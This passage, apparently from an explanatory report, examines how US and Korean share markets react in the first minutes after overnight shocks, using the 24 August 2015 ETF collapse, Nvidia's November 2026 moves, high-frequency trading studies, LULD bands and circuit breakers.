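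NYSE later cancelled about 4,341 trades in 251 securities. It also paid more than $5.77 million to member firms that filed claims for losses. In March 2026 it agreed to a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYSE to Pay SEC $9 Million Tied to 2023 Market Outage Turmoil* (2026).

Since the failure, NYSE has monitored directly whether each auction took place. A second person must approve marking a failed system check as resolved, and a separate check at start-up confirms that the backup is off. The main system now keeps its own record of completed auctions, so a false quote from the data feed can no longer cause it to skip one.

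## What happens in the first minutes after the open

After the opening auction, orders trade one at a time again, and each large sale can lower the price for the next seller. The first 15 minutes of the regular session typically have wider spreads, fewer waiting orders and larger price swings than the rest of the day. SEC staff described this pattern in a December 2015 research note, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the note's summary. Spreads still tended to be wider early in the day in 2025, according to the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*. LULD, or limit up-limit down, is the US rule that keeps each share within a moving price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge.

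Selling can trigger more selling in the first minutes after the open, even if every program works as designed. On 24 August 2015, hundreds of ETFs fell far below the value of the shares they held and then rebounded. By contrast, when Nvidia's chief executive resigned on 12 November 2026, most of the fall in its shares came before the open.

### How one sale leads to another

A market maker's program stops buying when it has bought as much as its owner allows. Suppose the limit is 10,000 shares and the program has bought 9,000 in a falling market. It can bid for only 1,000 more, and it will bid at a lower price because a further fall would now cost the firm more. The next large sale uses up the remaining bids sooner and pushes the price down further. The firm starts bidding normally again once it has sold or hedged some of its shares, or once prices swing less.

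A falling price also gives market makers a reason to buy, because they profit if it rebounds. Sokolov (2017), in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*, tested which motive is stronger, using Canadian data from 2006 and US data from 2014. The number of shares waiting in the order book generally rose with the size of the price move. Traders moved less than 6% of the waiting shares further from the current price. These results describe ordinary trading days, and the opposite happened on 24 August 2015.

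Stop-loss orders add to the selling. Such an order tells a broker to sell if the price falls to a chosen trigger, and it then usually becomes a market order, which accepts any price. Suppose an ETF closed at $100 and investors have stop-loss orders for 2,500 shares with a trigger of $95. Bad news opens the ETF at $94.50, and all of these orders trade at once against the waiting buyers:

| Price bid | Shares wanted | Stop-loss shares sold |
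|---|---|---|
| $94 | 500 | 500 |
| $92 | 500 | 500 |
| $88 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $80 | 2,000 | 500 |

The investors receive an average of $88.40, and the last 500 shares sell for $80, which is $15 below the trigger. The trade at $80 also sets off any stop-loss orders with triggers of $90 or $85. The selling ends when no triggers remain near the price, new buyers arrive or trading pauses. A stop-limit order, which also sets a minimum price, avoids a sale at $80. But with a minimum of $93, only the first 500 shares would have sold, and the other investors would still own a falling ETF.

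Arbitrage normally stops an ETF from falling far below the value of its holdings. Large firms called authorised participants can exchange ETF shares for the holdings. If the holdings are worth $100 and the ETF trades at $97, such a firm can buy the ETF, sell the holdings and keep up to $3 before costs. Its purchases push the ETF's price back up.

This calculation becomes unreliable when some of the holdings have not opened. Suppose half of an ETF's holdings have opened 8% lower and the rest still show the previous close. If the rest also open 8% lower, an ETF that was worth $100 is now worth $92. If they open only 2% lower, it is worth $95. At a price of $93, the ETF is either $1 too expensive or $2 too cheap. An arbitrage program that cannot determine which value is right will wait for a much larger discount or stop trading. It usually returns when more of the holdings have opened.

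Leveraged funds trade in the direction of the move because they promise a multiple of an index's daily return. The amount a fund must trade to restore its multiple is:

trade = *L* × (*L* − 1) × *r* × *A*

Here *L* is the multiple, *r* is the index's return and *A* is the fund's assets at the previous close. A fund with $100 million that promises twice the index's return starts the day with $200 million of exposure. After a 5% fall, it has $190 million of exposure but only $90 million of assets, so it must sell $10 million to bring its exposure back to twice its assets. A fund of the same size that promises the opposite of the index's return (*L* = −1) must also sell $10 million. Most leveraged funds make this adjustment near the close, so they affect the first minutes mainly if other traders anticipate it and trade early.

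Option dealers may adjust their positions throughout the day. A dealer who has sold put options loses money when the share price falls, and can offset the loss by selling shares short. The number of shares depends on the option's delta, the change in its value when the share price moves by $1. If a dealer has sold puts on 10,000 shares and the delta rises from 0.3 to 0.5 as the price falls, the dealer has to increase the short position from 3,000 to 5,000 shares. This selling stops when the price stops falling. If the price rises, the dealer buys shares back, which speeds up the rebound. A dealer who has bought puts trades the other way, which slows the fall.

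### The ETF collapse of 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, turbulence in markets abroad spread to New York before the open. The timeline below combines the SEC staff's figures with prices and pause times from *The ETF Stress Test of August 24, 2015*, a letter that critics of ETFs sent to the SEC. IVV, like SPY, is an ETF that tracks the S&P 500, and RSP tracks a version of the index that gives every company equal weight.

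| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:25–9:30 a.m. | Trading in S&P 500 futures pauses after they fall 5%, the most the rules allow |
| 9:30 a.m. | SPY and IVV both open about 5% below Friday's close |
| 9:30:25 a.m. | RSP pauses for the first time |
| 9:31 a.m. | IVV falls 10.8% within a minute and pauses |
| By 9:35 a.m. | SPY reaches its low, 7.8% below Friday's close; NYSE has opened 38% of its S&P 500 companies |
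| 9:36–9:38 a.m. | IVV resumes at $163.57, falls to about $148, rebounds to $179.93 and pauses again |
| By 9:40 a.m. | SPY is above its opening price |
| By 9:45 a.m. | NYSE has opened 86% of its S&P 500 companies |
| 10:30 a.m. | RSP resumes after its tenth pause |
| 4 p.m. | SPY closes 4.2% down |

In the minutes after the open, trading volume in the 41 largest companies was more than five times normal, and the number of shares waiting near the best price was more than 70% below normal, so trading per waiting share was roughly 17 times normal. For most ETFs, volume was at least five times normal and waiting orders were down by more than 90%, so the ratio was at least 50 times normal. These ratios are only a rough guide, because new orders replace those that trade.

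More than half of the 41 largest companies fell at least 10% at some point that day, compared with 30% of the smaller companies in the SEC staff's main comparison. The disruption therefore also affected frequently traded shares. Six of the 41 fell more than 20% soon after their opening auctions, but only one of the six had an LULD pause.

The NYSE's designated market makers delayed many openings that morning, which distorted the S&P 500 because the index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on their main exchange. A 7% fall in the index would have halted the whole market for 15 minutes. At its lowest the index was down only 5.2%, although SPY's holdings were down 8% at the prices of actual trades. According to NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity*, the exchange responded by automating more openings and publishing imbalances until each share opens.

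Late openings also made it harder to value ETFs. IVV traded far below the value of its holdings until 9:43, while SPY traded above the value of nearly identical holdings until 9:37, according to National Law Review's *SEC Calls for Enhanced Scrutiny of Exchange-traded Funds (ETFs)*. The fund issuer Global X ETFs says many market makers widened their spreads or withdrew their bids because they lacked reliable prices.

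But late openings cannot be the whole explanation. QQQ, an ETF that tracks the Nasdaq-100, fell as much as 17%, compared with about 10% for the index, and FA Magazine's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* points out that Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

Short-selling restrictions could also have hampered arbitrage. After a share has fallen 10%, short sellers must generally sell above the best bid, so an arbitrageur who buys a cheap ETF cannot immediately short the shares it holds. On 24 August this restriction applied to more than 2,000 securities, including 108 companies in the S&P 500. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, doubted that the restriction contributed to the disruption.

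Trading pauses slowed the recovery as well as the fall. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products (ETFs and similar securities), according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. About 80% of such products had no pauses. Nadig notes that 60% of the day's pauses came while prices were rising from their lows.

Repeated pauses can keep a fund from trading. RSP's pause times, for example, imply that it traded for only about three minutes in its first hour. Most of its trading periods lasted about 15 seconds, the time a quote must stay at the edge of its band to cause another pause. Eric Noll, chief executive of the broker Convergex, said that market makers often stayed out of the auctions that ended the pauses and so prolonged the cycle, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*.

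RSP's lowest trade was at $43.77, 43% below Friday's close of $76.38. If a stop-loss order with a trigger of $72.56, 5% below that close, had filled at the low, the investor would have received about 40% less than the trigger price.

### What caused the ETF collapse

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) studied 926 ETFs, of which 231 paused. They found that both extra trading and a drop in waiting orders contributed. The quarter of ETFs with the largest increases in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. For drops in waiting orders, the ratio was five to one.

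An ETF's usual correlation with the S&P 500 was an even stronger predictor of pauses. The most closely correlated quarter of ETFs were 21 times as likely to pause as the least correlated quarter. This may be because investors in a hurry to leave the US market sell ETFs that follow it, or because automated traders are more active in such funds. The public data used in the study do not identify traders, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

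SEC staff concluded that many sellers after the open were relatively insensitive to the previous day's prices. Stop-loss orders fit that description, but so do frightened investors and execution algorithms that must finish on schedule. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), in *US Equity Market Structure*, point to a large number of market and stop-loss orders. They worked for BlackRock, which issues IVV, so they had an interest in not blaming the design of ETFs.

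In their letter, the critics blame high-frequency and algorithmic trading for the fall, which they say was too large for individual investors' market orders to have caused. They cite only prices and pause times, which show how far ETFs fell but not who sold them.

It is also uncertain whether hedging by option dealers pushed share prices down. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) focused instead on how missing orders and LULD pauses in the share market affected options and futures.

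### Nvidia on 12 November 2026

Nvidia's shares began to fall the evening before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. They closed at $173.73 on Wednesday 11 November. They then fell about 9% in after-hours trading, following press reports about Huang's conduct and the board's plans to remove him, according to International Business Times UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns*. In the overnight session they traded at about $160.25, down 7.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia shares plunge nearly 10% after Jensen Huang’s exit as CEO*.

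At 9:14 a.m. on Thursday, with the resignation confirmed, the shares were down 11.9%. After the open they fell as much as 14%, to about $149. They recovered to $159.52 during the morning, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Stock Sinks 8% to $159 After Jensen Huang Resigns*. By early afternoon they were down 5%, at about $165, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia shares tumble after Jensen Huang resigns as CEO* (2026).

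Figures from two news agencies, relayed by other outlets, fit this sequence. Reuters reported that Nvidia's shares were down 7.6% in early trading, according to The Zimbabwe Mail (2026). Bloomberg put the largest loss of market value at $601 billion, about 14% of the company's value at Wednesday's close. By early afternoon the loss had shrunk to about $210 billion.

About 85% of the largest fall had therefore happened by 9:14 (11.9 of 14 percentage points). That proportion may have been higher by the open. The Tribune's *NVIDIA shares plunge over 13% after Jensen Huangs resignation* reports a price of $150.99, down 13.1%, but describes it as both a pre-market and an opening price. If it was the opening price, 94% of the fall came before regular trading began.

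Other companies' shares moved in ways that made sense given the news. Nvidia's rivals AMD and Broadcom rose, while CoreWeave, a data centre company that depends on Nvidia's chips, fell 14%. Nebius, another data centre company, fell about 21%, but it had also published a disappointing outlook that morning, so Huang's resignation was not the only cause. The S&P 500 was down 0.8% shortly after the open, according to Business Today.

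There were also plenty of buyers. More than 201 million Nvidia shares traded in the first half hour, compared with a three-month average of about 131 million, which is presumably a full-day figure. There is no sign of a malfunction in these reports.

The price may still have fallen too far. By mid-morning it had recovered from the further fall in the pre-market and the first minutes, and was almost exactly at its overnight level. If that fall was an overshoot, much of it occurred before 9:30. Investors may also have reconsidered what Huang's departure meant, since Nvidia's products and customers had not changed. The reports do not identify the sellers, so they cannot show whether automated traders caused the extra fall.

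### High-frequency traders in extreme moves

Studies with data on who traded can test whether high-frequency traders add to a price move or resist it. A trader supplies liquidity by leaving an order that others can trade against, and takes liquidity by sending an order that trades at once. In a falling market, a high-frequency trader resists the move if it buys more shares through its waiting bids than it sells through orders that trade at once.

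*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to Nasdaq trading in 2008 and 2009. The exchange had identified 26 high-frequency firms and marked their side of each trade. The figures below come from co-author Sokolov's thesis, which includes the paper.

The researchers divided trading in 40 large companies into 45.2 million ten-second intervals and selected the 0.1% with the largest price moves, after adjusting for market-wide moves. These 45,200 extreme moves averaged 0.478%. During the average extreme move, high-frequency traders took 2,296 shares in the direction of the move and supplied 2,539 against it. They therefore traded a net 243 shares against the move, rising to 546 in the largest quarter of moves.

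This average combines opposite results for two kinds of move:

| Kind of extreme move | Share of all extreme moves | Net trading by high-frequency firms, per company |
|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 43% | 1,296 shares against the move |
| Two or more companies at once | 57% | 549 shares with the move |

The researchers suggest that risk limits explain the change. When many share prices move together, a firm that supplies liquidity in all of them builds up a large position that could lose money in every share at once. The researchers estimate that the amount the fast firms stood to lose in the next ten seconds rose from $936 when one company's share price moved to more than $5,000 when more than ten companies' prices moved. The data did not include individual firms' holdings, so the researchers could not observe the limits directly.

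Nasdaq data show no sign that high-frequency traders set off the extreme moves. In the ten seconds before a move, these traders were on average trading in the opposite direction. The data don't cover other exchanges, where the same firms may have traded differently.

The study also leaves out the first five minutes of each session. On 24 August 2015, SPY reached its low by 9:35, so the study's method would have missed the initial fall. Two-thirds of the study's extreme moves occurred from September to November 2008, during the financial crisis.

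Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, a study of 148 sudden falls in the shares of 37 large French companies in 2013. Their data also included high-frequency trading by investment banks, which accounted for 61% of all trades and was left out of Nasdaq's list of independent firms.

According to Bellia and colleagues, most of the crashes began with fast trading by investment banks and their clients. Although the exchange paid market makers to supply liquidity, they then made the crashes worse, especially when several companies' shares fell together. Slower traders bought at the reduced prices.

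The two studies define an extreme event differently. Bellia and colleagues looked for a sustained fall that was large compared with the usual price swings. Their test statistic is proportional to:

average price trend ÷ volatility

On 25 June 2013, shares in the French company Technip fell 2.35% in 15 minutes and then partly recovered. The fall averaged only 0.026% per ten-second interval. Brogaard's method detects single large ten-second moves, so it would have missed this crash. Some fast traders may therefore resist a sudden jump but sell during a longer fall.

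Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019), in *HFTs and Flash Events*, found that the length of the interval also affects the results. They studied extreme moves lasting 1.5 seconds in 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010. High-frequency traders made these moves worse, while slower traders helped prices recover. A firm that sells in the first second and buys in the next nine could appear harmful in this study and helpful in Brogaard's.

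Brogaard's and Bellia's studies both find that fast traders are less helpful when many shares move at once, as they usually do after overnight news about the whole economy. The resignation at Nvidia was mainly news about one company, so Brogaard's results suggest that fast traders would trade against the price move. But all three datasets end by 2013, before either morning and before any trading by language-model agents.

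### Whether machines amplify shocks or reveal them faster

The prices of two funds on 24 August 2015 are strong evidence that trading itself can amplify a fall. SPY and IVV held the same companies, and both opened about 5% down. SPY then fell to 7.8% below Friday's close, and IVV to 26% below. News about the companies cannot explain that difference of 18 percentage points.

Investors' stop-loss orders, people delaying openings at the NYSE, and exchange rules that paused ETFs during their recovery added to the amplification from fast programs. A faster market maker with reliable prices would have reduced IVV's discount.

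Others can argue that trading algorithms mainly speed up a move that would happen anyway. Most of the market's fall that morning came before the open. SPY fell another 2.6 percentage points after it opened but recovered them within ten minutes, and it closed 4.2% down, nearer to its opening price than to its low. Nvidia's shares also fell mainly before the open, and those of its rivals and customers moved in different directions, as expected if traders were responding to the news.

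A rebound is the usual evidence for amplification, but a price can also rebound after a correct reaction if investors learn something new. New information is a less likely explanation when a price recovers within minutes, as SPY's did, than when it recovers over a morning, as Nvidia's did. Researchers would need data that identify the traders in the first five minutes to separate the two explanations.

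Either way, an investor whose stop-loss order sold Nvidia at $149 after the open missed a rise of about 10% by early afternoon.

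## Automatic price limits and trading halts

Three automatic mechanisms can restrict trading after an overnight shock. Price limits apply to index futures during the night. From 9:30 a.m., a circuit breaker can halt the whole US share market, and price bands limit the prices at which each share can trade. All three respond to the size or speed of a price move, whatever its cause, so they stop a correct reaction to news as readily as a malfunction. They are good at preventing trades at absurd prices, but researchers still disagree about whether halting the whole market calms a fall or speeds it up.

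The table assumes that the S&P 500 and its futures both ended the previous day at 6,000.

| Brake | New York hours | Trigger | Level in the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly limit on futures | 6 p.m.–9:30 a.m. | Move of more than 3.5% within an hour | 210 points | Two-minute pause |
| Overnight limit on futures | 6 p.m.–9:30 a.m. and 4–5 p.m. | 7% up or down | 5,580 and 6,420 | Trading continues, but not beyond the limit |
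| Circuit breaker, level 1 | 9:30 a.m.–3:25 p.m. | 7% fall | 5,580 | 15-minute halt |
| Circuit breaker, level 2 | 9:30 a.m.–3:25 p.m. | 13% fall | 5,220 | 15-minute halt |
| Circuit breaker, level 3 | 9:30 a.m.–4 p.m. | 20% fall | 4,800 | Market closes for the day |
| LULD bands | 9:30 a.m.–4 p.m. | Usually 5% or 10% from a share's recent average price | Separate for each share | Five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |

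### Overnight limits on index futures

CME Group, the Chicago company that runs the main market for US index futures, calculates its limits from a fixing price, *F*. This is the volume-weighted average price over the last 30 seconds before 4 p.m., according to CME Group's *Price Limits*. The overnight limits are:

lower limit = *F* × (1 − 0.07)

upper limit = *F* × (1 + 0.07)

CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* explains that the market stays open at a limit, but nobody can trade beyond it. In practice, trading can almost stop. Suppose bad news at 3 a.m. lowers the value of the index by 9%, to 5,460. Many traders would sell at the limit of 5,580, but an informed buyer has no reason to pay 120 points too much. The rest of the fall has to wait until 9:30, and any program that uses the futures price to value shares is using a number about 2% too high.

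From 9:30 a.m., the futures halt when the share market does, and they have no upper price limit during the regular session, according to a notice by the broker Yuanta Futures (2020) that cites CME.

### The market-wide circuit breaker

The circuit breaker compares the current level of the S&P 500, *I*, with the previous day's close, *C*:

fall = (*C* − *I*) ÷ *C*

A data system checks the index once a second from 9:30 a.m. When the index has fallen 7%, the system alerts the exchanges, and each halts the shares listed on it. After 15 minutes, the exchanges reopen those shares with auctions. Level 1 and level 2 can each halt the market only once a day.

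The calculation starts from the previous close, so the more the market falls on overnight news, the less it can fall after the open before the breaker halts trading. If news takes the index from 6,000 to 5,610 at the open, it is already down 6.5%, and a further fall of 30 points, or about 0.5%, halts the market.

### Price bands for each share

LULD uses a more recent starting point. Its reference price, *R*, is the average price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes, and its bands are:

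price band = *R* ± (*R* × percentage)

For shares that closed above $3, the percentage is 5% if the company is in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large companies. It is also 5% for the more active ETFs, and 10% for most other shares. Shares that closed at $3 or less have wider bands. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower band, or the best bid rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders there. Otherwise trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

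The bands are now the same width at the open as at midday. Until a rule change in February 2020, they were twice as wide at the open for some shares. They still double in the last 25 minutes before the close for the larger companies and active ETFs.

The first reference price of the day is normally the opening auction price. If a share closes at $100 and opens at $75 after a failed drug trial, the 5% bands are $71.25 and $78.75. LULD allows the whole overnight fall of 25% and limits only the prices of later trades. This is suitable when the opening price reflects the news correctly, but the bands cannot correct a wrong opening price.

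A thinly traded share may open without an auction trade, in which case its reference price is the previous close. If such a share closed at $20 and is now worth $15, its 10% bands are $18 and $22. Nobody can trade it at $15 until a pause and a new auction have reset the bands.

A share can also fall steadily without triggering a pause, because the reference price falls with it. Suppose a large company's share opens at $100 and loses $1 a minute. After 15 minutes the five-minute average is about $87.50 and the lower band is between $83 and $84. The share has lost 15%, but at $85 it is still above the band, so trading has not paused. This may be one reason most of the very large companies whose shares plunged on 24 August 2015 had no LULD pause.

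Pauses are concentrated near the open. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 10,763 pauses during the year, of which 1,823, or 17%, came between 9:30 and 9:45 a.m., a period that makes up less than 4% of the session. Pauses were rare among large companies. The roughly 1,000 with 5% bands together averaged one early pause every five trading days. About one in nine contacts with a band during the year led to a pause, so most ended within the 15 seconds allowed before a pause begins.

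### Protection in the overnight session

LULD does not apply outside the regular session, so the exchanges designed separate price bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The SEC approved them in August 2026, in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), and the exchanges expected to introduce them on 6 December. The bands did not have to be in place before overnight trading started, according to the LULD Plan's submission letter.

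The overnight bands use two prices, the official close and the last trade of at least one round lot before 7:45 p.m.:

lower band = 0.8 × the lower of the two prices

upper band = 1.2 × the higher of the two prices

If a share closes at $100 and trades at $90 after poor results that evening, the bands are $72 and $120. Including the after-hours price lets the bands reflect news that companies publish after the close. For shares that closed at $1 or more, each band must also be at least $3 from its starting price. A $10 share can therefore trade between $7 and $13, or 30% in each direction. The percentage used to set the bands is larger for leveraged ETFs.

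These bands stay fixed all night and do not follow the price. Reaching one does not automatically pause trading. Staff at the exchange that lists the share can decide to halt trading in it, for example if traders keep sending orders outside the bands. The halt lasts until the overnight session ends.

The 20% limit would normally prevent a one-share trade 30% below the previous close, like those in SK Hynix, but would allow a mistaken trade 19% below it. Private overnight venues already used the same limit, and the exchanges plan to revise it once they have collected data.

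The bands end at 4 a.m. because many companies publish news before the open, and the exchanges did not want bands based on the previous day to restrict prices. The pre-market therefore has no LULD or overnight bands for five and a half hours. Some exchanges have their own checks in these hours. NYSE Arca, for example, applies a price check to limit orders in all its sessions, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Arca Launches Overnight Trading Hours*.

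### Nvidia's recovery on 23 November 2026

Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive before the market opened on Monday 23 November, eleven days after he resigned. Share prices had fallen sharply the week before and were already rising in pre-market trading when the news came out, according to Ziady and Towfighi in *Nvidia shares soar 29% premarket after Huang reinstated as CEO*. After the announcement, Nvidia was up 29%, Nasdaq-100 futures 6.9% and S&P 500 futures 4.3%.

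At about 9:20 a.m., the Nasdaq-100 futures reached their upper limit of 7%. CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026) and other reports call this a halt. Under CME's rules, the 7% limit prevents trades at higher prices but does not halt trading. The futures may also have paused for two minutes because they had risen more than 3.5% within an hour, which would explain why the reports use the word "halt".

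The limit held for ten minutes at most, since it ended at 9:30. By 10:23 the Nasdaq Composite, a broader index of shares listed on Nasdaq, was up 6.9%, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nasdaq Rockets 7% in Massive Tech Rebound as Nvidia Soars*. The futures limit was therefore close to the level the share market reached on its own, and it probably did little harm or good.

CoinGape reports final gains that day of 7.68% for the Nasdaq Composite and 5.34% for the S&P 500, while Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq, Dow, S&P 500 Futures Gain As Jensen Huang’s Return To Nvidia* reports 6.51% and 4.73%. The closing levels resolve most of this discrepancy. Friday's levels in the table are calculated from the index levels and point gains at 10:45 a.m. in The Korea Times' *Wall St roars back as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as CEO* (2026).

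| Index | Friday's close | Monday's close | Calculated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 22,617.73 | 24,089.56 | 6.51% |
| S&P 500 | 6,911.76 | 7,237.17 | 4.71% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 48,168.65 | 49,595.31 | 2.96% |

Asianet Newsable's percentages are right or nearly right. CoinGape's larger figures probably date from earlier in the day. Nvidia itself closed 31.48% higher, and more than 90% of that gain came before the open, when no price band applied.

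No market-wide halt exists for a rise of this kind. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers, in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. SEC staff later argued that such halts should be reserved for falls so abrupt that buyers might run out and exchanges might close without coordination. A rise rarely creates that danger. When prices fall, investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell, and their selling can force others to sell. Traders who have bet on a fall may have to buy during a rise, but most investors own shares and can wait.

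A rise can still be a mistake, for instance after a false headline, and people who buy at the top then lose money. LULD gives some protection because its bands limit rises as well as falls. A market-wide halt for rises of 7% would not have been triggered on 23 November, since even the highest reported gain in the S&P 500 was well below that.

### Seoul on 6 November 2026

South Korea's main share index, the Kospi, opened 2.24% down on Friday 6 November 2026. At 9:03 a.m., with the index 8.52% down, the Korea Exchange halted the market.

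Korea's circuit breaker has three levels, set at index falls of 8%, 15% and 20%, and the index must stay beyond the first level for a minute before the exchange acts. UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026), which describes an earlier halt on 15 October, reports that trading then stops for 20 minutes, during which traders can cancel orders but not send new ones. A ten-minute auction then reopens the market. At the third level, the market closes for the day.

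The Kospi had closed at 5,383.80 on Thursday, so the first trigger was at about 4,953. According to International Business Times Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*, it stood at 5,263.26 at 9:01. It must then have lost about 300 points within two minutes. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix make up more than half of the index, so heavy selling in those two shares was enough to stop trading in all shares.

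The index reached a low of 4,911.28 and closed 6.02% down, so it had recovered more than a quarter of the fall it had made by the time of the halt. The halt may have helped, but the government also held an emergency meeting that day. Investors were reacting to real news, chiefly fears that the result of the US midterm elections would reduce spending on AI. It was the tenth or eleventh market-wide halt of the year, depending on the count, so Korean traders had a lot of practice at anticipating one.

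The trading halt in Seoul did not stop trading in US-listed ETFs that hold Korean shares, because 9:03 a.m. in Seoul is 7:03 p.m. in New York, when after-hours trading is still open. During a halt, the ETFs' prices may move away from the value of their holdings, and their spreads may widen.

Korea also has a milder measure, called a sidecar, which stops program trading for five minutes while other investors continue trading. Program trades are computer-generated orders for groups of shares, often combined with trades in index futures. The sidecar starts when futures on the Kospi 200, an index of 200 large companies, have risen or fallen by at least 5% for one minute. After a fall, it suspends the programs' sell orders (Han, 2026, *Sell-side sidecar activated on Kospi after index futures post steep fall*). The exchange also uses it after rises. On 28 October 2026, after record results from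 SK Hynix, it suspended program trading at 9:53 a.m. with the Kospi up about 4.5%, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026).

A sidecar suspends program trading for five minutes, so arbitrage programs cannot pass a fall in futures on to shares. People can still sell, and the suspension affects programs that are working correctly as well as any that are malfunctioning.

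On 5 November, the day before the halt, the exchange used a sidecar at 10:16 a.m., when the Kospi was down 4.67%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kospi sidecar triggered as AI jitters hit*. The index closed down 5.28%, so the sidecar evidently did not reverse the fall, but one day is not enough to tell how far prices would have dropped without it.

### The four halts of March 2020

The US circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges and FINRA examined the halts with advice from BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and four large trading firms.

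| Date | Price range of SPY before the open | Halt began | Largest fall in the S&P 500 | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 8.6% | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 7.9% | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 10.0% | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 4.5% | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

On the first three mornings, S&P 500 futures had already reached their overnight lower limit, which was then 5%, and could not trade lower. But SPY had no limit in the pre-market and swung by 8% to 10%, compared with an average pre-market range of 0.66% in January. Anyone who relied on the futures price on those mornings therefore missed part of the fall.

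On 16 March, trading halted across the market one second after the open, before the opening auctions for most S&P 500 stocks had finished. The 15-minute halt in effect postponed the open to 9:45. The working group considered ruling out halts so early in the day but decided against it.

The halts worked mechanically in the share market. All of the more than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. CME was slower to halt futures because its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. In the meantime, about 4,400 futures and options contracts traded. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the data feed after the halts began.

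The working group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence was that quotes changed less from second to second after trading resumed. It also found that the opening and reopening auctions together had about the same volume as opening auctions in January, so the halts had not driven traders away.

The evidence that halts calm prices is weaker than it looks. Three of the halts came in the first minutes of the session, when prices are usually most volatile, so some of the improvement would have occurred anyway. The working group compared the halt days with other days, but no market had suffered the same shock without a halt. Its members also administered the rules they were judging.

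The halts did not stop the fall either. After each one, the S&P 500 dropped further below the 7% trigger later that day. If the news justified lower prices, this was not a failure.

CME responded with two rule changes, set out in *Amendments to the Overnight Trading Hours Price Limits* (2020). In October 2020 it widened the overnight limit from 5% to 7%, to match the first level of the circuit breaker, and added the 3.5% hourly limit. It also began to reopen the main index futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, which gives traders five minutes of futures prices to go by before shares reopen.

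Overnight trading still has no equivalent of the daytime halt. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver argues that futures should halt and reopen after a large overnight fall, as they do by day, instead of staying at the price limit. It also wants rules that coordinate futures and shares before the open. As a market maker, Optiver would benefit from being able to trade and hedge in those hours, but its argument fits what happened to SPY and the futures in March 2020.

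### Whether a halt attracts selling

A trader who knows that trading will halt if the price falls to a certain level has a reason to sell before then. If enough people do, their selling pushes the price towards that level, which economists call the magnet effect.

Trading halts are riskiest for investors who bought shares with borrowed money. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money. After the market falls 6%, the fund has $4 million of its own money left. If trading halts with the market down 7% and resumes with it down 10%, the fund loses that $4 million. If it sells half its shares when the market is down 6%, it keeps about $2 million, but the sale pushes the market closer to the 7% fall that triggers the halt.

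*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market that halts trading at a set price. As the price approaches that level, volatility and trading rise sharply, and the halt becomes more likely. A 2017 working paper by Chen, Petukhov and Wang found that a circuit breaker also tends to lower share prices. Investors in the model trade to share risk, and a halt stops them when they most need to do so. The 2024 paper reports data that support the model's predictions. It also finds that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall.

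The case for halts is based on a different problem, that traders do not all have the same information. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy cites a 1991 model by Greenwald and Stein as an example of this approach. When prices are falling fast, a trader willing to buy after a 7% drop cannot tell whether the sellers know something, or what the price will be when the order arrives. Such buyers may stay away until the price is far too low. A halt gives them time to find out whether there is something they don't know, and the reopening auction lets them specify the price they are willing to pay.

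Whether a halt helps depends on why buyers are missing. If they need time or information, a halt can bring them back. If everyone already knows the news and some investors have to reduce their risk, a halt blocks trades that both sides want. After an overnight shock, traders have hours to read the news before the market opens at 9:30, which weakens the case for halting trading seconds later. But traders also learn from the opening how many others want to sell, and they may need a few minutes to respond.

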